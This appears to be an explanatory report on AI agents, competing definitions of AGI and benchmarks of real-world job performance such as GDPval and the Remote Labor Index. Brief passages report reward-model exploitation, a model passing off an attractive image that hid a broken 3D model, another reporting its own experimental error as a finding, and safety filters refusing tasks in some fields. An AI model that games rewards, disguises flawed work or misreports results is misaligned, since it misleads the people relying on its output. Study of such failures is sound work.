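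With Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its scaffold for programming. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and can search earlier windows for details it did not write down, such as a requirement in an old message or the output of a test. Neither method changes the weights. The Codex method helps only if the agent records the right things or knows to search for them, and researchers disagree about whether this amounts to learning.

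### Teams of agents

A single agent works on one task at a time and has one context window for the entire project. In a team, a lead agent divides the work and gives parts to other agents, which run at the same time, each with its own window. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described this arrangement in February 2026, when Anthropic's programming tool began to support it. The difficulty is coordination, since agents can duplicate one another's work or build on something that has changed.

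Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows both the difficulty of such work and what a team of agents can achieve. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in 129 pages. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published in September, describes the first complete formal proof. Claude wrote its 13 million lines, which include 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. In Xena's blog post *FLT* (2026), a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof congratulated Anthropic and noted that the agents had followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument.

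Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics. It recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and showed the agents which pieces were ready to work on. A researcher also gave the agents direction.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a repeat without the platform or the researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, produced a formal proof in 28.7 hours. The proof was a seventh as long as the first one and took about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost about $80,000.

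The agents used ordinary tools. Each had its own isolated virtual computer, because earlier teams of 100 sharing one machine had often run out of memory, disk space or processing power. They stored their work in Git, a standard system for managing changes to code, and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The lead received 19 automatic messages about the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

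The second team also had a considerable head start. Anthropic supplied the theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas that the first project had proved. Formal mathematics also suits a team unusually well, because it divides into exactly stated pieces and a computer can verify each piece before anyone relies on it. A thousand agents writing a business plan would have no such check, so the result is better evidence about coordination than about office work in general.

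### One assignment from request to submission

One OSWorld 2.0 task shows how these parts combine in an office. The user asks for help submitting a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow and says little else. A guideline open on the screen gives the account codes and the rules for attaching documents.

The agent first reads the guideline and plans the work. It then uses the computer to open the evidence, which is spread across receipts and electronic tickets in the user's email and travel charges in a bank account. It uses reasoning to match the charges with the receipts and work out the correct amount. The form also requires employee details that the user did not provide, and the agent has to infer that they are in an earlier expense report.

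By this time the agent may have taken a hundred steps or more. Useful notes would list the documents found, the amount and code for each, and what remains to be done. One agent is enough for a single claim, but if the user had twenty trips to claim for, a lead agent could give each trip to a helper and check the totals itself.

While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. An agent that read the inbox only at the start will miss it and submit the wrong claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask. Finally, it attaches the supporting files, reviews the form against the guideline and submits the claim. The benchmark's program then inspects the claim and its attachments. A developer could use the same kind of inspection as a training reward, much like a unit test for code.

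The first agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 handled individual actions well but failed when they dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Only six of the 108 assignments require a question to the user and only ten change while the agent works, so a high overall score would be weak evidence that an agent can ask when it needs to or adapt to changes.

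### What still depends on instruction tuning

DeepSeek's experiment shows unusually clearly what reinforcement learning on checkable answers leaves out. R1-Zero was excellent at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. On IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, it met all the requirements in only 46.6% of cases. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's responses to everyday requests with a reference model's, it won 24.7% of the time.

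The company returned to methods from the first section to make the released model, DeepSeek-R1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning that used reward models for helpfulness and safety as well as automatic checks. IF-Eval rose to 83.3% and AlpacaEval to 87.6%. The AIME score hardly changed overall, from 77.9% to 79.8%, because later reinforcement learning reversed a drop to 59.0% caused by the early fine-tuning.

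To handle the expense claim, an assistant similarly has to treat a brief sentence as an assignment, respect the user's limits, judge when a question is worth an interruption, and explain the result clearly. Helpers in a team also have to do what the lead asks. Developers can train some of this with automatic checks, such as whether a form has the right code, but much of it has no reference answer for a program to check against. For the rest, they still rely on demonstrations and on models of human preference, which have the same weakness as in 2022. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because with more such steps the model began to exploit the reward model's errors.

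## What would it mean for AI to do any job as well as a human?

Agents can now file some expense claims and prove some theorems with little help. How far they are from doing any job depends on what "doing any job" means. The best-known attempt at a definition is in OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This looks easier to apply than a definition of intelligence because economists already measure paid work. But the wording leaves several choices open, and whether a system qualifies can depend on those choices.

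### The choices inside the Charter's definition

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much human help a system may have. An AI that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct saves the lawyer some time, but it does the lawyer's work only if the client can sign the draft as it is. Banning all human contact would be too strict, though. In the expense-claim task, the agent had to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records, as a good employee would have.

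"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that company definitions could refer to the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average of everyone. A randomly picked adult cannot do surgery, so an AI could beat that adult and still be a dangerous surgeon. Working surgeons are a better comparison, but beating the best of them is much harder than beating a typical one. Taken literally, "outperform" also excludes an AI that is exactly as good as the people it replaces, even if it costs a tenth as much.

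Whether an AI can do "most" jobs depends on how the jobs are counted. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, weights them by money. In his "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI and it does the work. The threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money. Suppose an economy has 60 workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 who earn $90,000. An AI that could do only the better-paid jobs would cover 40% of the jobs but 67% of the wages, so it would meet Mann's threshold even though it couldn't do most of the jobs by number.

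Whether one counts tasks or jobs matters even more. A task is one piece of work with a result, and a job is the changing set of tasks and responsibilities one worker holds. If every job consisted of ten equally valuable tasks and AI could do nine of the ten in each, it could do 90% of the work but no entire job. Surveys that ask AI researchers about tasks and occupations separately get forecasts decades apart.

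"Economically valuable work", read literally, includes building houses and cleaning hospitals. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI meant to include such physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Some other definitions, such as Ethan Mollick's, cover only work on a computer.

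The work that employers pay for also changes. When a machine does a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls and people move to work that the machine cannot do. If the Charter refers to whatever work people are paid for at the time, the standard rises as AI improves, and AI might never meet it while most people still have jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a threshold, common in forecasting, that avoids this by using a fixed set of jobs. AI meets the threshold if it could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it.

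The Charter's word "systems" is plural, so a collection of specialists could qualify, with one for tax returns and another for circuit boards. OpenAI later used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. A single system that can do everything is probably harder to build, but a collection will fail at any job nobody has built a specialist for.

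Finally, the Charter does not mention cost. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per fully completed assignment, including the cost of failed attempts. Each assignment typically takes a skilled person an hour or two. Few employers would pay that price, even though the AI can do the work.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft put the term "AGI" into a contract, so they needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved it. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

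At one stage, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were to decide whether the company had reached AGI, using the Charter's definition. VentureBeat questioned whether so few people should decide this when experts disagreed about what AGI was. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more measurable condition. OpenAI would need systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract added this condition to the work-based definition. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

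Profits are easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they don't measure how much of that work AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion from tools that help people work, without automating a single job. Competition could also keep profits low even if AI did most jobs. And because the condition concerned the ability to generate profits, the two companies could still have disagreed about whether it was met before the money came in. Fletcher and Vu Khan add that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness, since so much depends on whether the company declares AGI.

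In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again, so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless. It remained unclear how the panel would work and which definition of AGI it would use, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

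In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

OpenAI said it chose the new terms for simplicity and certainty, so the episode does not prove that the Charter's definition is impossible to apply. But the two companies had a strong financial interest in a clear answer and nearly seven years to produce a public test based on that definition, and they agreed on fixed dates instead.

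AGI has also become less prominent in OpenAI's statements of purpose. The Charter uses the abbreviation twelve times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the new Microsoft agreement, uses it twice and does not define it. OpenAI's mission is still to make AGI benefit everyone, however.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to a fuller account in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Brockman thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has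 reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, went further, reporting that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI and quoting the Charter's definition. But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said only that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This exchange, which appears in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, supports Willison's conclusion about the clause.

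Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about how people may look back on this period, not as a report that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. OpenAI did publish test results for Astra, including 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Many jobs need that ability, but the score does not measure what share of paid work Astra does better than people. Bauschard found no public evidence that the share was more than half.

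### Definitions based on ability

Other definitions compare abilities without reference to the economy. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rate systems on performance and generality. The lowest level for AI, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The next three levels are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. Competent means at least the 50th percentile, Expert the 90th and Virtuoso the 99th. Superhuman means better than everyone. A Competent AGI reaches the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because the models were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most tasks.

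This scheme is clearer than the Charter about which humans to compare AI with. It also counts a system that could do the work, even if laws or customs prevent anyone from using it. Morris and colleagues think the Charter's threshold best matches Virtuoso AGI. That seems high, because an AI that narrowly beat the typical worker in most occupations would satisfy the Charter's wording.

The levels are still hard to apply. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and did not specify the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse and propose five degrees of generality.

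*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of results on human ability tests, and adapts those tests for AI. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
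| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and leave out specialised job skills and physical abilities, so GPT-5's total of 57% is not the share of jobs it could do. Even a system that scored 100% might not be a competent tax accountant, just as a well-educated adult might not be. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026.

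### The averaging objection

The total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however good its mathematics. A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score pulls the whole result down. With each score on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 gets

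(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.

GPT-5's zero for storing memories makes its geometric mean zero, whatever its other scores. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that scores 0.3 on storage and is otherwise the same as GPT-5. On the published scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, because the calculation replaces the zero score with one millionth. With one hundredth instead, the published scores would give about 39%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of formulas ranging from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. That average is also sensitive to how zeros are treated, so the exact percentages mean little.

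The underlying objection, that strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another, often holds for jobs. A nurse who forgot every patient overnight could not compensate with excellent arithmetic. However, jobs need different abilities to different degrees, and a translator of written documents can manage without a sense of rhythm. Tools can also fill some gaps. For example, an AI agent can keep notes to make up for some of the memory it lacks. No formula for combining test scores can determine whether those notes are good enough for a particular job.

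*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, would avoid the averaging problem by reporting how a system compares with people on each of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The people would be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That is a reasonable comparison for general intelligence, but an employer compares a candidate accountant with other accountants. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do.

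### Ability and economic value

Aguilera Briones has a different objection to all the economic definitions, which is that economic value is not a mental ability. An employer might replace a worker with a system whose abilities do not match the worker's because it is cheap and can handle a huge volume of work. AI could also match people at things nobody is paid to do. A definition based on the labour market therefore mixes a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. Morris and colleagues had made a similar point in 2023, noting that a system might be able to do valuable work but never produce that value for legal, ethical or social reasons.

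Aguilera Briones also gives the best defence of the economic definition, arguing that AGI matters to society because of its effect on work. A definition tied to work measures that effect directly, whereas people would have to guess at it from scores on memory and reasoning tests.

The objection is strong against using job losses as a measure of intelligence, but weaker against the question of whether AI can do any job. Whether a system can do the work to the required standard is a different question from what it costs and whether employers use it. The two can't be fully separated because, as Aguilera Briones points out, it is hard to establish that AI could do a job without deploying it, so some of the evidence about ability has to come from real workplaces.

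### The bar for any job

From here on, the standard is that AI can do any job as well as a competent worker, without a human having to correct or complete the result before it can be used. A competent worker is roughly in the middle of the people who do that job for a living, as in Morris and colleagues' Competent level. The AI may receive the instructions, feedback and answers to questions that such a worker would receive. Either a single system or a team of specialist systems can meet the standard, provided that no human has to fill gaps between the specialists. The jobs are those that people hold today, so the standard stays the same as automation changes what employers pay for.

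This test is easier than the Charter's definition because AI only has to match a competent worker, but harder because it has to do so in every job. An AI that outperformed people in nine out of ten occupations would meet the Charter's definition but fail this test. Because AI can fail on a single job, the share of work it can do is usually more informative than a yes or no.

Whether AI can do a job well is a separate question from what it costs. An AI may do the job well at a price nobody would pay, and the price can fall without any change in what the AI can do. Physical work also needs a separate answer because it depends on robots as well as models, so AI might be able to do every desk job before it can install a kitchen. In some jobs, customers or the law may require a human, however good the AI's work is.

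## How well do current systems do work taken from real jobs?

The most direct test of whether AI can do a job is to have it do the job for several months. That is slow and hard to grade, so researchers instead give AI models work that people have already been paid to do and compare the results with a professional's. Scores on these tests vary widely. In September 2025, the best model on one test matched or beat experts in 47.6% of comparisons. A month later, the best agent on another test did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Both figures have since risen a lot, but they remain far apart.

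### Office tasks that experts compare

The higher score comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), such as finance, health care and manufacturing. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled each duty in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its duties were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones. Together, people in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

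The list includes lawyers, software developers, private detectives and registered nurses. The nursing tasks cover only work a nurse could do at a computer, so scores on them don't measure how well a system could look after a patient.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product that an expert made. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded guide to booking the club's accommodation. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and usually about five, before it was included.

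OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for the published results. Other experts in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, which they ranked. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

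The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the experts prefer the AI's work. Some published figures also count ties, which raises the score, and Epoch AI charts the two versions separately. If an AI and a human expert did equally good work and graders called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, the AI would win 40% and tie 20%, for a total of 60%. A score of 50% with ties included therefore means that the AI is still somewhat behind.

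Claude Opus 4.1 had the best first result, with 47.6% wins and ties. In 2026, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the best model in a poster, also titled *GDPval*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. OpenAI reported higher scores for newer models, with 83.0% wins and ties for GPT-5.4 in its March 2026 announcement and more for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed results on dozens of tests but none for GDPval. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes newer scores on GDPval tasks, but it uses an AI model as the judge, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

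The human experts agreed with one another about which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The difference is small, but an automated grader can be consistently biased towards a certain kind of product, and averaging over more tasks does not remove that bias.

In the first round, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not supply one. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious layout faults.

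Some of these mistakes were careless, and a better prompt could prevent them. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, including by viewing its files as images. The share of runs in which it inspected its output rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Layout faults remained in 64% of the PowerPoint files.

GDPval's standard is in one respect higher than that of a competent worker, because it compares the AI with people who have long experience and strong records. Many mid-career accountants might also lose to those experts. OpenAI did not test typical workers, so nobody knows how they would score.

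The test is easier in other respects. The request contains everything the AI needs, and the AI has one attempt, with no conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten know-how, personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people. A win rate also does not show how badly the AI lost. A report slightly less polished than the expert's counts the same as one with a ruinous error, though an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

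### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from complete freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers hired through Upwork, an online marketplace, paying an average of $41 per project. They also obtained a few dozen projects from elsewhere. They checked 550 candidate projects for completeness and quality and kept 240.

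Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the product the professional delivered. The subjects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production, data analysis and video games. A project took the professional an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $632.60 (median $200). Together the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991.

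Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and give the AI's work one of three grades. The lowest grade means that a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. The middle grade means that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does. The top grade means that it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the top two grades. Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree about 94% of the time.

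Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project. They abandoned this approach because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard, particularly in design. For example, a logo can have the right colours, dimensions and file format but still not be good enough for any business to use.

Manus, a general-purpose agent, had the best result when the index appeared in October 2025. Its automation rate was 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public table of results, includes a breakdown of the early failures:

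| Kind of failure | Share of failed projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings or 3D models |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Videos that stop early, missing files |
| File problems | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose design changes between views |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways. Most of the successes were in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

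By July 2026, the best automation rate was 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a slightly higher 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluators had judged when the US government restricted access to the model. If the other 22 projects had all failed, the rate would have been 14.6%.

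A rate of 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects. If these were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would run from about 11% to 20%, so the increase from six projects to 38 is far too large to be luck. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the conditions also changed. The budget per project rose from $30 for the first agents to $50 in the July tests, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. In those tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when the project needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had the same programs and a second agent checking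 their work, so Fable 5's lead over them is probably due more to the model, though its larger budget may have helped.

The rejected work now looks much better than it did in 2025. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring was clearly better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, so a jeweller could not have sold it as finished work.

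Another client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures, so the picture did not show the design the client would receive.

A judge who looked only at the picture could easily miss that deception. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files in the appropriate programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. Its developers adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

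The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers could use it to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but not to measure how much of the work an employer could use. The Center for AI Safety says the judge makes errors because judging a 3D project requires skill with 3D software, which is among the things current agents do worst. An AI judge therefore tends to miss faults in the same areas where the AI worker makes them.

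### Work at a single employer

GDPval and the RLI gather work from many people who have no further connection with the test. Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the smaller trial that inspired this test. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents some tasks from Ho's own job. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

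For its larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks were in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

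Epoch graded the results using a rubric for each task, which listed the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements in October 2026.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission, even though that score sounds like about two-thirds of the work. A rubric gives credit for each requirement separately, but an employer needs all of them met. If a report has 20 requirements and the AI meets 13, someone still has to find and correct the seven failures. Finding them can take much of the time the AI saved, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which parts are wrong.

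The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report with working code, clear charts and a sensible question would earn many points on a rubric even if a mistake like this made its conclusion false.

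Models did best on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or work out a standard from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The model put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models with public weights had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

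Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is some of the clearest evidence in the exercise, because an employer with high standards found the AI's work good enough to change its own practice.

But removing tasks that AI has mastered also holds down the average. If all tasks count equally, adding a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise the leaders' 65% to about 68%. The effect is small so far, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks, the score could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better measure of progress.

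In November, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The first two have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six met the standard for employees.

The Epoch tests are very small, and one research group's work is not typical of office work. Epoch's staff also know a lot about AI and may notice errors that another employer would miss. But the people who set the tasks know exactly what they need, and they have to rely on the work they accept. People who write general benchmarks seldom have either advantage.

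### Tests of the hardest work

Agents' Last Exam is a test for agents that use a computer. OpenAI reports scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, and 48.7% for Fable 5. These averages cover tasks of very different difficulty. Fable 5 passed no tasks in the hardest group, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, released a test called GDPx on November 1, 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the government's list of occupations. They expect the effects of AI to be very uneven across the economy, and point out that many tasks are not worth the price of the most expensive models. They think a test of those models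 should concentrate on the fields where the models will matter most.

GDPx therefore omits government and real estate. Its 206 tasks, which SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialist companies, cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and research on AI itself. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%.

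Models lose some points for reasons unrelated to skill. Safety filters stop certain models from attempting some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, and unattempted tasks earn no credit. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main ranking is all-or-nothing. Kan and colleagues think either version is defensible. A company that needs help with biology cannot use a model that refuses, but the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

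GDPx is useful for comparing the best models because of the fields it covers, and it is hard enough to leave room for later models to improve. For the same reasons, 19.3% is not an estimate of how much legal or scientific work AI can do. A set of routine contracts would have produced a much higher figure than a set of the most demanding cases.

### Why the scores differ so much

The first GDPval and RLI results appeared about a month apart, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% came mostly from differences between the tests, not from progress in AI. Much of the gap is probably due to the kind of work each test contains. GDPval includes some video and engineering files, but it leans towards documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Mazeika and colleagues say it shows near-human performance on work that many professions share, such as writing and web searches. The freelance market has far more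 design, audio and video work, which requires an agent to operate specialised programs and keep many files consistent. The RLI's early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks.

Task length is less likely to explain why models do worse on the RLI than on GDPval. The average RLI project took a professional about four times as long as the average GDPval task, but within the RLI, models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but current models can't do at all. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

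The two tests also have different standards, though both compare the AI's work with a professional's and both count ties. A GDPval grader only has to say which product is better, while an RLI evaluator has to decide whether the client would accept the work. If both slide decks have faults, a GDPval grader may prefer the AI's deck even though a client would send it back. An AI's report might also lose to one from an expert with 14 years' experience and still be usable. The share of AI work that an employer could use without changes could therefore be higher or lower than a GDPval score of 83%.

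Another difference is how much the AI has to find out for itself. GDPval requests spell out the whole task, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Epoch's tasks may have been difficult partly because the models had to work out which of the available materials mattered. Missing context can't explain the low scores on the RLI, where the brief and input files also contain enough information to do the project.

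Partial credit makes Epoch's 65% look much closer to GDPval's 83% than it is. Suppose an AI does ten projects with 20 requirements each. If it meets 13 requirements in every project, it scores 65% on the rubric without finishing any of them. It would get the same score by finishing six projects and meeting only ten requirements in total across the other four. Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 have the same problem.

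The RLI and the Epoch reports come closest to testing whether AI can do a job without human correction, because they measure whether someone would accept the finished work. In mid-2026, the best models could complete about one in six of the RLI's freelance projects to that standard and could not yet do most of the work in the Epoch reports. But the RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that require conversations with the client, so one in six is not an estimate for remote work in general. AI might be able to do far more of the work in an office that handles mostly routine documents.

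| Test | Work | Standard | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
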